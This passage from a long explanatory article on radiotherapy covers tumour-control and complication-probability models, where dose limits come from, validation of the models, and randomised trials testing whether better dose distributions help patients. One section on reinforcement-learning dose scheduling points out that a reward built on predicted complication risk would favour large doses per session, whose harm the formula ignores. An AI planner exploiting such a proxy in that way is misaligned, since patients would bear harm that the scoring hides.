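| 15 sessions of 4 Gy | 60 Gy | 84 Gy | 140 Gy |

Both schedules have the same effect on the tumour. The second has a lower total dose, so it looks gentler on a dose-volume histogram, but any healthy tissue that gets the full dose suffers about 20% more late effect. A limit in plain grays, such as 26 Gy for the parotid, therefore applies only to a particular session size, usually about 2 Gy to the target.

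### The chance of controlling the tumour

A tumour stays away if no cell capable of regrowing it survives. Suppose it starts with *N* such cells. On average *NS* of them survive the whole course, where *S* is now the fraction left after all the sessions. If the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare independent events, the probability that none is left is

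$$\mathrm{TCP} = e^{-NS} = \exp\left(-N e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{BED}}\right)$$

If a tumour has a billion cells and receives a BED of 84 Gy, an α of 0.30 per gray leaves an average of 0.011 surviving cells and gives a TCP of 99%. If α is 0.25, the average is 0.76 cells and TCP falls to 47%. Both values of α lie within the range that Ghislain and colleagues took from the literature for head-and-neck tumours, and clinics cannot routinely measure α in a particular patient. The formula also ignores regrowth during the seven weeks of treatment.

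This makes TCP a poor predictor of whether this patient will be cured, but it is better at showing why underdosing is dangerous. With an α of 0.30, cutting the dose in every session by 10% lowers TCP from 99% to about 81%, and a 19% cut lowers it to about 7%. In real groups of patients, the cure rate falls more gradually because tumours differ in sensitivity, and a modest underdose makes little difference to patients whose tumours are very sensitive or very resistant.

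### The chance of a complication

An organ at risk rarely gets an even dose, so the NTCP calculation first boils the histogram down to one number. The generalised equivalent uniform dose, or gEUD, is the even dose that should do the same harm:

$$\mathrm{gEUD} = \left(\sum_i v_i D_i^{1/n}\right)^{n}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of the organ that receives dose *D<sub>i</sub>*, and *n* (not the number of sessions) describes how the organ fails. With *n* = 1, gEUD is the mean dose, which suits an organ like the parotid, where the spared part keeps working. With *n* near zero, gEUD approaches the maximum dose, which suits the spinal cord, because damage at one level cuts off everything below it. If half an organ gets 50 Gy and the other half 2 Gy, gEUD is 26 Gy for *n* = 1 and 48 Gy for *n* = 0.05.

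The Lyman model, also known as the Lyman–Kutcher–Burman model, then converts gEUD into a probability:

$$\mathrm{NTCP} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mathrm{gEUD} - TD_{50}}{m \cdot TD_{50}}\right)$$

*TD*<sub>50</sub> is the uniform dose at which half of such organs develop the complication. *m* sets how gradually the risk rises with dose, so a smaller *m* gives a steeper curve. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

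For the parotid, the parameters come from 222 patients in Michigan and Utrecht. Researchers placed small cups over the ducts of 384 glands, stimulated them with citric acid, and measured the saliva before treatment and a year afterwards. They counted a gland as damaged if its flow had dropped below a quarter of what it had been. The best fit was a *TD*<sub>50</sub> of 39.9 Gy and an *m* of 0.40, with *n* fixed at 1. For a mean dose of 26 Gy, the fraction inside Φ is (26 − 39.9)/(0.40 × 39.9) = −0.87, and Φ(−0.87) is 19%. Other doses give:

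| Mean parotid dose | Predicted risk for that gland |
|---|---|
| 15 Gy | 6% |
| 24 Gy | 16% |
| 26 Gy | 19% |
| 28 Gy | 23% |
| 40 Gy | 50% |

Predicted risk rises smoothly with dose, with no jump at the 26 Gy limit. A plan at 25.9 Gy passes and one at 26.1 Gy fails, although their predicted risks differ by only about a third of a percentage point. Plans at 15 Gy and 25.9 Gy both pass, although the second carries three times the predicted risk. Leiden chose a limit of 28 Gy, where the predicted risk on the same curve is about four percentage points higher than at 26 Gy.

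### Where the limits come from

The parotid limit was first based on an apparent threshold. *Radiotherapy Dose-Volume Effects on Salivary Gland Function* (Deasy, Moiseenko and colleagues, 2010) lists the studies behind the limit, which had between 39 and 142 patients each. In the best known, from Michigan in 1999, stimulated saliva seemed to fall abruptly towards zero above a mean dose of about 26 Gy. That study put *TD*<sub>50</sub> at 28 Gy, but it had only three measurements between 30 and 40 Gy. When the Michigan researchers added more patients and pooled their data with Utrecht's, the threshold disappeared and *TD*<sub>50</sub> rose to about 40 Gy.

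The dose limit depends as much on how damage is defined as on the data. Deasy and colleagues call the 25% flow cut-off arbitrary. They also quote a fit in which a gland's flow six months after treatment is roughly *e*<sup>−0.054*D*</sup> of its original value, where *D* is the mean dose in grays. This curve reaches 25% at 25.7 Gy, close to the familiar limit. If damage had been defined as losing half the flow, the same curve would have given a limit of about 13 Gy. The limit also depends on when flow is measured, since glands often recover over about two years.

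Deasy and colleagues wrote their paper for QUANTEC (Quantitative Analyses of Normal Tissue Effects in the Clinic), a set of reviews published in March 2010 that covered most organs at risk. They advised keeping one parotid below about 20 Gy or both below about 25 Gy, and then reducing the dose as far as target coverage allows, because even below 10 Gy a lower dose usually means better function. The numerical limits became more widely known than the advice to go below them. According to the editorial *Modeling for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Toxicity to Improve Therapeutic Ratio*, copies of QUANTEC's dose tables hung in most planning offices.

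QUANTEC improved on the previous standard, a compilation by Emami and colleagues. *Application of Radiomics for the Prediction of Radiation-Induced Toxicity* notes that this compilation rested mainly on expert consensus. But QUANTEC's own data came mostly from 3D-conformal radiotherapy, an older technique that gave organs fairly even doses. Modern plans shape the dose around an organ, so a mean dose of 26 Gy today can reflect a very different pattern from the same mean in the 1990s.

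A later project, HyTEC, did the same for treatments that give very high doses in a few sessions. It based its limit for brain damage on 51 pooled reports, mainly on tumours that had spread to the brain and on malformed blood vessels. Because HyTEC left out studies made up only of gliomas, *Intracranial dose constraints in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma* examines whether such a limit carries over to glioblastoma, an aggressive glioma that starts in the brain. For some organs, there is little data to pool. *Estimating the tolerance of brachial plexus to hypofractionated stereotactic body radiotherapy* found two limited published datasets for the nerve bundle that serves the arm, although clinics had by then treated more than two million patients on two makes of machine alone.

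### Heart dose after breast cancer

Dry mouth from radiotherapy shows up within months. Heart disease after breast radiotherapy takes much longer to appear, and researchers still disagree about how strongly it depends on dose.

Part of the heart lies behind the left breast. US cancer registries showed that women irradiated for left-sided cancer between 1973 and 1982 had a higher death rate up to 10 to 20 years later. In 2013 Darby and colleagues compared 963 women who had a heart attack or another major coronary event after radiotherapy with 1,205 who didn't, all treated in Sweden or Denmark between 1958 and 2001. Each extra gray of mean heart dose raised the rate of major coronary events by 7.4% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 14.5%). The increase began within five years and continued into the third decade. The researchers found no threshold dose, although *Heart toxicity from breast cancer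 radiotherapy* notes that the increase was not statistically significant below 2 Gy.

The 7.4% is relative. If a woman's risk without radiotherapy is 5%, a mean heart dose of 4 Gy raises it to about 6.5%.

Later cohorts don't agree on how steeply heart risk rises with dose. *Cardiovascular Complications of Pan-Cancer Therapies* reports 16.5% more events per gray over nine years (interval 0.6% to 35%) in a group of patients whose heart doses came from CT-based plans. Struikmans, Petoukhova and colleagues (2024), in *Is the risk of ischemic heart disease in women after radiotherapy*, found estimates from 0% to 19% per gray across the studies they compared, and two recent studies from Germany and Denmark did not confirm a dose effect. They also criticise Darby's data because only paper charts were available for estimating the earliest patients' heart doses, and smoking status was unknown for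 more than half the women.

Their main argument comes from a randomised trial of 4,004 women, half of whom had extra radiotherapy to lymph nodes near the heart. A planning study suggested that this adds 13.9 Gy to the mean heart dose when the cancer is on the left. If each gray raises the rate of coronary events by 7.4%, the rate should roughly double. But after almost 16 years, 1.4% of the women in each group had died of heart disease, with no difference between left-sided and right-sided cancers.

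Struikmans and colleagues conclude that clinics should stop using mean heart dose as a planning limit. The trial alone doesn't justify going that far.

There were only about 28 heart deaths in each arm. If the extra dose had doubled the risk for the half of the women with left-sided cancer, the count would have been about 42 against 28, a difference that chance could hide. But in the pooled results of eight trials with 12,167 women, treating the lymph nodes also caused no visible increase in deaths from causes other than breast cancer over 15 years.

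Others still rely on the 2013 slope. *Estimated Doses to the Heart, Lungs and Oesophagus* uses it to estimate the risks of UK treatment between 2015 and 2023, and reports that in Darby's data the mean heart dose predicted events better than the dose to the main artery at the front of the heart. Struikmans and colleagues would look at the coronary arteries and the left ventricle instead. Nobody disputes that a lower heart dose is better if the rest of the plan is no worse. The slope matters when sparing the heart means giving less dose to lymph nodes that may contain cancer, and planners facing that choice today can't tell whether each extra gray to the heart raises the risk of cardiac events by 0% or 19%.

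### Why the curves may mislead a planner

A planner wants to know what would happen to this patient if the organ got less dose, but the curves come from comparing different patients, whose doses usually differed for a reason. For example, a large tumour beside the jaw means a high jaw dose, and it may also mean surgery or tooth extractions that themselves harm the bone. *A marginal structural model for normal tissue complication probability* (2023) notes that earlier NTCP models mostly aimed to predict patients' risks and didn't treat the effect of dose as a causal question.

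Two studies of osteoradionecrosis, the death of jawbone after radiotherapy, tried to separate the effect of dose from that of other factors. *Causal Machine Learning Analysis of Empirical Relative Biological Effectiveness (RBE)* (2025) found that clinical factors significantly distorted the apparent effect of dose. *Causal machine learning reveals age-dependent radiation dose effects on mandibular osteoradionecrosis* (2026) adjusted for such factors in 931 patients and still found that a higher dose raised the risk by an average of 9 to 14 percentage points. The increase was more than 22 points in patients aged 50 to 60 and minimal in those over 70. Dose therefore seems to cause the damage, but a single curve for all ages would be wrong for most of them. The adjustment works only if the records include everything that influenced both the dose and the jaw, which is hard to achieve with hospital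 records.

Organ doses also rise and fall together. A beam that crosses one salivary gland often crosses another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Deasy and colleagues report that dose to the mouth's lining, which holds many small salivary glands, was an independent risk factor in some datasets but not others, probably because the clinics used different techniques. The submandibular glands under the jaw make most of the saliva at rest. In one group of Utrecht patients treated without any attempt to spare these glands, 36% had a severely dry mouth during the day a year after treatment, and 56% had one at night. The night-time complaints were associated with poor submandibular function. The Dutch national model for dry mouth originally used the dose to only the parotid gland farther from the tumour. According to *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck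 cancer*, the current version uses the doses to both parotids and the submandibular glands.

The average dose to a gland may not fully predict harm, because it ignores where in the gland the dose falls. In rats, irradiating the upper half of the parotid does more harm than irradiating the lower half. Deasy and colleagues suspect that a similar difference in people explains part of the spread in published *TD*<sub>50</sub> values. Patients also differ in their sensitivity to radiation. *Award winning studies focus on reducing radiotherapy risks* (Freeman, 2023) describes a study of 1,482 men with prostate cancer in which a genetic score separated those more and less likely to have urinary problems at the same bladder dose.

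Small datasets can produce parameters that make no sense. In *Benchmarking of radiobiological NTCP models in head and neck radiotherapy*, Mondal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) adapted the Lyman model to 51 patients at an Indian hospital, three of whom had moderate or severe dry mouth. They obtained a parotid *TD*<sub>50</sub> of 34.1 Gy and an *m* of 0.11. These values give a risk of 1.5% for a gland at 26 Gy, compared with 19% on the Michigan and Utrecht curve. At the group's mean parotid dose of 42.8 Gy, they give a risk of 99%, although only 6% of the patients had the complication. The study reports an accuracy of 90% to 94% for its Lyman models, but with so few cases, predicting that nobody would have a complication scores just as well. Mondal and colleagues warn that accuracy here mostly reflects the majority of patients, who had no complication.

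### Testing the models on new patients

The usual reply is that a model can be useful for comparing plans without being right about everything. The best evidence comes from external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from elsewhere.

*Comparing supervised and semi-supervised machine learning approaches in NTCP modeling* distinguishes between a model's calibration and its discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates of a complication. It discriminates well if it predicts higher risks for patients who develop the complication than for those who don't. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the complication than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

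*Validated prediction of xerostomia in a real-world population* (Dalqvist, Rancati and colleagues, 2025) tested the Dutch dry-mouth model on 674 patients in Stockholm. The model predicted moderate or severe dry mouth in 36% of them, and 30% had it. The calibration slope was 1.16, where 1 is ideal, so risk rose with dose slightly more steeply than the model predicted. The AUC was only 0.62, down from 0.72 in the Dutch patients.

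The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The model had little information to tell the Stockholm patients apart, since their doses were fairly similar and most had no record of how dry their mouths were beforehand. When a planner compares two plans for one patient, the patient's age, genes and earlier symptoms are the same in both, so the comparison depends on how risk changes with dose, which the model predicted well.

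Other tests have given weaker results. *Modelling Radiation-Induced Salivary Dysfunction during IMRT and Chemotherapy for Nasopharyngeal Cancer Patients* reports a slope of 0.77 in 38 new patients with the same cancer and 0.50 in 93 with other head-and-neck cancers. It confirmed the effects of dose but not those of age and smoking. For swallowing problems, *Independent validation of a dysphagia dose response model* found that a revised version of the Dutch model fitted its patients better than the original. *Risk prediction models for dysphagia after radiotherapy* reviewed 25 models and rated every study at high risk of bias.

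How much a wrong slope matters depends on the decision. Dutch hospitals use NTCP to decide who gets proton therapy, which is scarce and expensive. They make a proton plan and an X-ray plan for each patient and compare the predicted risks. According to *Impact of reduced robustness settings on the necessity for proton therapy*, a patient qualifies if protons lower the predicted risk of a single moderate complication by at least 10 percentage points, or of a severe one by at least 5. *De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy* reports that about 35% of eligible patients at Groningen qualified, based on the predicted risks of three complications six months after treatment.

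Suppose protons would lower the parotid dose from 26 Gy to 15 Gy. On the Michigan and Utrecht curve, the risk would fall from 19% to 6%, and that 13-point drop would be enough. If the true slope were half as steep and the risk at 26 Gy were still 19%, the risk at 15 Gy would be about 11%. The proton plan would still be better, but the 8-point drop would not be enough.

Ranking two plans that differ only in parotid dose doesn't require a model, because a lower dose is better. A model is useful when one plan spares the parotid and the other spares the larynx. The ranking then depends on how the two slopes compare, and a slope of 0.5 for one organ and 1.16 for the other could reverse it. The validation studies support using NTCP for the first kind of comparison much more than for the second.

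### Rewarding a planner for predicted outcomes

If the aim is to avoid complications, it seems natural to reward an AI planner for lowering their predicted probability (NTCP). A reward based on dose alone counts every gray equally. *Automating proton PBS treatment planning for head and neck cancers* (2024) criticises earlier systems for this and argues that a cut of 10 Gy should earn more at 60 Gy, where the danger is high, than at 15 Gy. On the parotid curve, going from 40 Gy to 30 Gy lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, while going from 15 Gy to 5 Gy lowers it by less than 5. A reward based on NTCP would include this difference, and it would have no sudden step at 26 Gy for a planner to aim at.

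Some systems optimise predicted outcomes. *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation* (2022) describes one that adjusts treatment to raise the predicted chance of tumour control and reduce the predicted chance of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs.

Ghislain and colleagues brought the Lyman model into a reinforcement-learning study, but they used it only to score the finished treatments. Their system chose how much dose to give each day, and it worked on a simulated tumour. The simulation is a flat grid of 50 by 50 squares on which healthy and cancerous cells consume sugar and oxygen, divide and die. Treatment starts once there are 9,000 cancer cells. Every 24 hours the system sees how many cells of each kind remain and gives 1, 2, 3 or 4 Gy, and the linear-quadratic model determines which cells survive. The reward,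 which they took over from Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation*, is

$$r = -\frac{d}{400} + \frac{c - 5h}{100{,}000}$$

where *d* is the day's dose in grays, *c* the number of cancer cells killed and *h* the number of healthy cells killed. One healthy cell counts as much as five cancer cells, and each gray costs as much as 250 cancer cells. The system learned to open with 4 Gy, which killed 82% of the cancer cells and 12% of the healthy ones, and to use smaller doses later.

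They then compared its schedules with standard ones over 100 simulated treatments for each cancer:

| Complication | NTCP, standard schedule | NTCP, learned schedule | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal bleeding | 10.7% | under 0.01% | 28 → 8 |
| Dry mouth | 80.4% | 31.3% | 30 → 10 |
| Lung inflammation | 99.4% | 61.9% | 29 → 11 |

The learned schedules eliminated every simulated tumour. The paper's abstract reports reductions in healthy tissue damage of 10.7%, 49.1% and 37.5%, but these are percentage-point differences in modelled risk, and no patients were involved. The simulation is also far from clinical reality. Under the standard schedule, it puts the risk of pneumonitis for lung patients at 99%, and the actual rate is far below that.

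The tumour, at 9,500 cells, is also far too small. The learned head-and-neck schedule gives 34 Gy in ten sessions, about half the usual dose. With an α of 0.30 and an α/β of 10 Gy, an average of 0.01 cells would survive, so control is almost certain. The same schedule would leave more than a thousand survivors among the billion cells in the earlier example.

The dry-mouth figure also treats everything on the grid outside the target as the organ at risk, and with the chosen *n* of 0.01 it depends almost entirely on the hottest part of that region. The parotid measurements support an *n* of about 1. In addition, the NTCP formula takes the total dose without correcting for session size, although the learned schedule relies on large sessions. A risk of 31.3% corresponds to a gEUD of about 32 Gy, or 3.2 Gy in each of ten sessions. In late-reacting tissue, that does as much harm as 40 Gy in sessions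 of 2 Gy, which would raise the risk to about 49%. The same correction lowers the standard schedule's risk from 80% to about 77%, so the improvement shrinks from 49 points to roughly 28.

Ghislain and colleagues tested what happens when the simulation's assumptions are wrong. Moderate changes in the tumour's sensitivity made no difference to the system's success. With the most resistant rectal tumours in the published range, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Retraining the system on those tumours raised the average dose from 63 Gy to 75 Gy and the predicted risk of bleeding from 32% to 58%, but the system still cured none of them. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* concludes that such methods need reliable simulators and careful clinical validation before they can reach patients.

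As a next step, Ghislain and colleagues propose putting NTCP into the reward. Training would then favour anything that lowers the NTCP formula's output, including large doses per session, whose extra harm the formula leaves out.

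## Does a better dose distribution give patients a better result?

Dose-response curves come mostly from patients who happened to receive different doses. Randomised trials are a better test because researchers assign patients to one kind of plan or another by chance, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. The researchers then follow both groups for years. Several such trials now have results, and the group with the better dose distribution has not always done better.

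### Surrogate endpoints

Trials of all kinds can involve a long wait for outcomes. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug can count strokes, which takes years, or measure blood pressure after a few weeks. A surrogate endpoint is an early measure that researchers have tested as a stand-in for the later outcome in judging treatments. A measure such as mean parotid dose can be called a proxy without that testing.

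The statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard definition in 1989. Call the treatment *Z*, the early measure *S* and the true outcome *T*. *S* is a surrogate for *T* if a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatments do not differ in *S* is also a valid test of the hypothesis that they do not differ in *T*. Prentice turned this into four conditions that researchers can check against trial data:

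1. The treatment affects *S*.
2. The treatment affects *T*.
3. *S* predicts *T*.
4. For patients with the same *S*, the treatment makes no further difference to *T*.

In symbols, the fourth condition is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

This condition is the demanding one because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through *S*. In radiotherapy, it would mean that two otherwise similar patients with the same dose figures have the same prospects, whatever planning method or type of beam produced those figures. A trial can refute the condition but can't quite prove it, because it can miss a remaining effect, as small trials often do.

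The third condition is much easier to meet, but it is not enough, because a measure can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatment works better. If patients whose plans meet every criterion are cured more often than the rest, the reason may simply be that a small tumour far from any organ at risk is easier both to plan for and to cure. To find out whether *S* predicts the effects of treatment, researchers need many trials. They measure the differences in *S* and *T* between the two groups in each trial, then check whether the difference in *S* predicts the difference in *T* across trials. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, as opposed to individual-level surrogacy.

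In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves *S*, a better *S* goes with a better *T*, and the treatment still makes *T* worse. This sounds impossible, but some invented numbers for two planning methods show how it happens:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that meet all the criteria | 50% | 90% |
| Tumour control when the plan meets them | 80% | 70% |
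| Tumour control when it doesn't | 60% | 50% |
| Tumour control overall | 70% | 68% |

With either method, tumour control is 20 percentage points higher among patients whose plans meet the criteria, and the new method produces far more of these plans. Overall tumour control still falls, because the new method also lowers every patient's chance of tumour control by 10 points through some effect that the criteria don't measure. For example, it might fit the dose so tightly around the target that a small movement leaves part of the tumour outside.

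After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, doctors gave such patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on placebo.

### Do patients with poor plans do worse?

Because no one would randomise patients to a bad plan, the evidence on bad plans comes from large drug trials in which reviewers graded every patient's radiotherapy.

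In the best known of these trials, TROG 02.02, hospitals in several countries tested the drug tirapazamine in advanced head-and-neck cancer. The drug made no detectable difference to survival, but the quality of the radiotherapy apparently did. Peters and colleagues reported in 2010 that about a quarter of the plans had broken the trial's rules. Reviewers judged about half of these, or 12% of all plans, bad enough to seriously reduce the chance of controlling the tumour. Among patients who received at least 60 Gy, 50% of the 87 with such plans were alive after two years, compared with 70% of the 502 whose plans had followed the rules from the start. The treated area was free of tumour in 54% of the first group and 78% of the second.

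Some of this gap may have other causes. Nearly 30% of patients at hospitals that enrolled fewer than five patients had seriously deficient plans, compared with about 5% at hospitals that enrolled 20 or more. A hospital with little experience of these cancers may also manage chemotherapy and side effects less well. However, the largest gap was in regrowth within the treated area, which is the harm we would expect from underdosing the target.

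The other large review is more useful because its reviewers gave three grades instead of separating good plans from bad. *The Impact of Clinical Trial Quality Assurance on Outcome* (Zhong, Men and colleagues, 2019) analysed 767 patients from RTOG 0522, a US-led trial of the drug cetuximab that enrolled patients with advanced head-and-neck cancer between 2005 and 2009. Reviewers had graded each patient's target contours, organ contours and target dose as "per protocol", "variation acceptable" or "deviation unacceptable". They used fixed limits to grade the dose. On one measure, a plan was per protocol if at least 99% of the target received 65 Gy, acceptable if 97% to 99% did, and unacceptable below that. Other limits covered how much of the target could receive too much dose, and the plan's worst result set its grade.

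The comparison with local control, meaning no regrowth at the original site, came out like this:

| What the reviewers graded | Per protocol | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Grades that differed in local control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target contours | 54% | 40% | 6% | Per protocol from acceptable (*p* = 0.004) |
| Organ contours | 57% | 40% | 3% | Per protocol from acceptable (*p* = 0.043) |
| Target dose | 64% | 27% | 9% | Unacceptable from per protocol (*p* = 0.020) and from acceptable (*p* = 0.006) |

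A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. When plans were graded on dose, the 67 patients with unacceptable plans had worse local control than either of the other groups, which did not differ measurably from each other. When contours were graded, local control differed between the top two grades, but neither differed measurably from the bottom grade. Zhong and colleagues call this result unreasonable and attribute it to the small number of unacceptable contours, 46 for targets and 24 for organs.

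None of the grades was associated with overall survival. For spread to distant parts of the body, only the comparison between acceptable and unacceptable dose was significant (*p* = 0.043). Comparing three grades in pairs, for three things graded and three outcomes, gives 27 comparisons. One or two of these should fall below 0.05 by chance, and five did. I put little weight on the two at 0.043.

Plan grades also did little to help predict which patients would relapse. Zhong and colleagues built a model of local control from facts such as tumour stage and age, and scored it with the c-index, a version of the AUC that measures how well a model ranks patients by who relapses first. Adding the grades raised the score only from 0.622 to 0.632. The gain could be this small even if a bad plan can be dangerous for the patient who gets it, because only 9% of patients had unacceptable dose and most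 relapses happened for other reasons. Confounding is also a problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that a plan may fall short because the planner lacked skill or because the tumour overlapped an organ at risk, and tumours like that may be harder to cure with any plan.

### Sparing an organ on purpose

Researchers can run randomised trials for organs at risk, giving some patients a plan that spares an organ and others the usual plan, which doesn't.

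*Parotid-sparing intensity modulated versus conventional radiotherapy in head and neck cancer (PARSPORT)* (Nutting, Morden and colleagues, 2011) did this for the parotid glands with 94 patients at six British centres. Half received conventional radiotherapy, with beams from the left and right that passed through both glands. The other half received IMRT, and planners aimed to keep the gland farther from the tumour below 24 Gy. The mean dose to that gland was typically 61.0 Gy with conventional treatment and 25.4 Gy with IMRT.

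A year later, 74% of the conventional group and 38% of the IMRT group had a moderately or severely dry mouth. After two years, the figures were 83% and 29%. On the Michigan and Utrecht curve, the risk that the spared gland fails drops from 91% to 18%. The curve describes single glands and the trial counted patients' complaints, so the figures needn't match exactly, but the curve correctly predicted a large benefit.

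The trial's figures also allow a rough check of Prentice's fourth condition, taking saliva flow from the spared gland as *S*. Some patients in each group had no measurable resting flow from that gland after a year. If flow captured the whole effect of the treatment, dry mouth should have been equally common among these patients in both groups. But it affected 19 of 25 (76%) after conventional treatment and 8 of 18 (44%) after IMRT. With so few patients, part of the gap may be due to chance. Patients also knew which treatment they'd had, which may have influenced their reports. Still, saliva flow probably misses some of the benefit, even though it is a step closer to the patient's experience than dose is.

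Unexpectedly, more patients had moderate or worse fatigue during treatment with IMRT (74%) than with conventional radiotherapy (41%). Nutting and colleagues then went back to some of the plans and found that IMRT had delivered 20 to 30 Gy to the posterior fossa, the lower back part of the skull that holds the cerebellum and brainstem. Conventional plans had delivered about 6 Gy. Part of the dose taken away from the parotids had gone to this region, which they had not planned to examine. They suggest the higher dose there may explain the fatigue.

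PARSPORT was too small to show whether sparing the parotid gland reduced the chance of cure. There were 12 recurrences in or near the treated area with IMRT and 7 with conventional treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None was in the spared parotid tissue. Ruling out a five-percentage-point loss in two-year survival would have required more than 900 patients.

The same British researchers later tried to protect hearing. *Results of a multicentre randomised controlled trial of cochlear-sparing intensity-modulated radiotherapy* (Nutting, Morden and colleagues, 2018) reports their COSTAR trial, in which 110 patients with parotid cancer had either conventional radiotherapy or IMRT that spared the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear. IMRT lowered the typical cochlear dose from about 56 Gy to 36 Gy, below the accepted limit. After a year, 39% of the conventional group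 and 36% of the IMRT group had lost hearing. Only 67 patients had complete hearing tests, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as PARSPORT's.

DARS is the cleanest of these experiments, because both groups had IMRT with the same prescription. In one group, planners also limited the dose to the pharyngeal constrictors, the throat muscles that push food down (Petkar, Rooney and colleagues, 2016). According to results published in 2023, this lowered the typical dose to the upper and middle muscles from about 57 Gy to 50 Gy, and to the lower muscle from about 50 Gy to 28 Gy. The 112 patients did not know which plan they had. A year later, the group with the lower muscle dose scored 77.7 on a swallowing questionnaire that runs from 20 to 100, and the other group scored 70.6 (*p* = 0.037). The researchers had designed the trial to detect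 a difference of 10 points, often taken as the smallest that matters to patients. So the benefit was probably real but modest on average.

### When more dose to the tumour shortened lives

Clinics have treated inoperable stage III lung cancer with about 60 Gy since the 1970s, according to *Role of Intermediate dose escalation of radiotherapy*. The tumour often grows back where it was treated, so a higher dose seemed an obvious improvement. In early trials without a comparison group, patients who received 74 Gy with chemotherapy lived for a median of about 24 months, compared with about 17 months for patients who had received 60 Gy in an earlier trial.

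The formula for tumour control also predicts a better chance of control at a higher dose. With a billion tumour cells, an α of 0.30 per gray and sessions of 2 Gy, the predicted chance is 66% at 60 Gy and more than 99% at 74 Gy.

Bradley, Paulus and colleagues tested this in RTOG 0617, reported in *Standard-dose versus high-dose conformal radiotherapy with concurrent and consolidation carboplatin plus paclitaxel*. The Hospitalist reported that the trial randomised 464 patients to 60 Gy over six weeks or 74 Gy over seven and a half. After 18 months, the tumour had grown back locally in 25% of the 60 Gy group and 34% of the 74 Gy group. Median survival was 28.7 months with 60 Gy and 20.3 months with 74 Gy. The risk of death was 56% higher with 74 Gy, according to The ASCO Post's *'Less Is More' with Regard to Adjuvant Radiation*.

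The 60 Gy patients in this trial lived longer than the 74 Gy patients in the early trials. So at least part of the apparent advantage of 74 Gy came from comparing patients treated in different periods, with different scans and chemotherapy.

Why patients given the higher dose did worse is still unclear. One possible reason is the longer treatment, since tumour cells can regrow during the extra days. A course of 74 Gy takes at least 51 days, and *Significance of overall concurrent chemoradiotherapy duration on survival outcomes*, a study of 956 patients, found worse survival when treatment lasted more than 49 days. The formula that Zhong and colleagues use for head-and-neck cancer subtracts 0.6 Gy for every day after the 28th. At that rate, the 11 extra days would cancel 6.6 of the 14 extra grays, which might explain why a higher dose would bring only a small benefit, but not why it would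 do harm.

The other possible explanation is damage to healthy tissues. MDedge reported severe inflammation of the oesophagus in 17.4% of the high-dose group and 5.0% of the standard group, although lung damage was about equal. A later analysis found that patients died sooner when more of the heart received 40 Gy. *Higher Radiation Dose to the Immune Cells Correlates with Worse Tumor Control* links a higher dose to circulating immune cells with both recurrence and death. *Optimized radiotherapy to improve clinical outcomes for locally advanced lung cancer* suggests that heart and lung damage contributed, as did the longer treatment. But nobody randomised patients to different heart doses, and large tumours near the heart raise the heart dose and independently shorten life.

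This is close to a textbook surrogate paradox. A higher tumour dose seemed to go with longer survival, but the new treatment raised the tumour dose and patients who received it died sooner. Ranking the two treatments by tumour dose, or by the control probability calculated from it, would have favoured the worse one.

### Protons against X-rays

Protons stop inside the body, so a proton plan usually gives healthy tissue less dose than an X-ray plan with the same target dose. Trials comparing the two are therefore a natural test of whether a better dose distribution helps patients.

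The test does not isolate the effect of the planned dose distribution, though. Lebow and Shih (2026), in *Evolving role of proton therapy in contemporary oncology*, note that the depth at which protons stop is uncertain, and that their biological effect per gray varies and can be higher near the end of their path. Clinics usually assume that a gray from protons has 1.1 times the biological effect of a gray from X-rays, wherever it is deposited. A proton plan could therefore harm an organ more than the organ's dose-volume histogram suggests, in which case Prentice's fourth condition would fail.

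The PARTIQoL trial randomised 450 men with low- or intermediate-risk prostate cancer to protons or intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) at 29 US centres. It enrolled patients from June 2012 to November 2021 and reported in September 2024, after a median follow-up of five years. The main outcome was bowel function two years after treatment, because the rectum lies right behind the prostate. *IMRT and proton therapy offer equally high quality of life* (2024), a release from the American Society for Radiation Oncology, gives average scores out of 100 as 91.8 for IMRT and 91.9 for protons. The ASCO Post's *Proton Therapy and Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Localized Prostate Cancer* reverses the two scores, but the difference is only 0.1 points either way. Five years after treatment, the cancer had not progressed in 93.7% of the IMRT group and 93.4% of the proton group.

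Both groups had started at about 93.6, so the average man's score fell by less than two points after IMRT, which left protons almost no room to do better. The trial was also too small to detect differences in rare second cancers, which a lower dose to the rest of the body might help prevent. It also took so long that proton technology improved in the meantime. *Long-Term Patient-Reported Bowel and Urinary Quality of Life* notes that about half of the trial's proton patients had passive scattering, an older technique that shapes the dose less precisely. In that paper's own study, which was not randomised, all the proton patients had the newer technique. It found a meaningful loss of bowel function after IMRT but not after protons. The newer technique may explain this result, but so may differences between the men who chose each treatment.

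**Throat cancer in Britain.** The two throat-cancer trials appeared in *The Lancet* within three months of each other in 2026 and at first seem to contradict each other. *Proton beam therapy for oropharyngeal cancer (TORPEdO)*, by Thomson, Price and colleagues, reports a trial that randomised 205 patients at 20 British hospitals, with two assigned to protons for every one assigned to IMRT. Both groups received 70 Gy and the same chemotherapy. One of the two main outcomes, measured a year after treatment, combined dependence on a feeding tube with severe weight loss (at least 20% of body weight).

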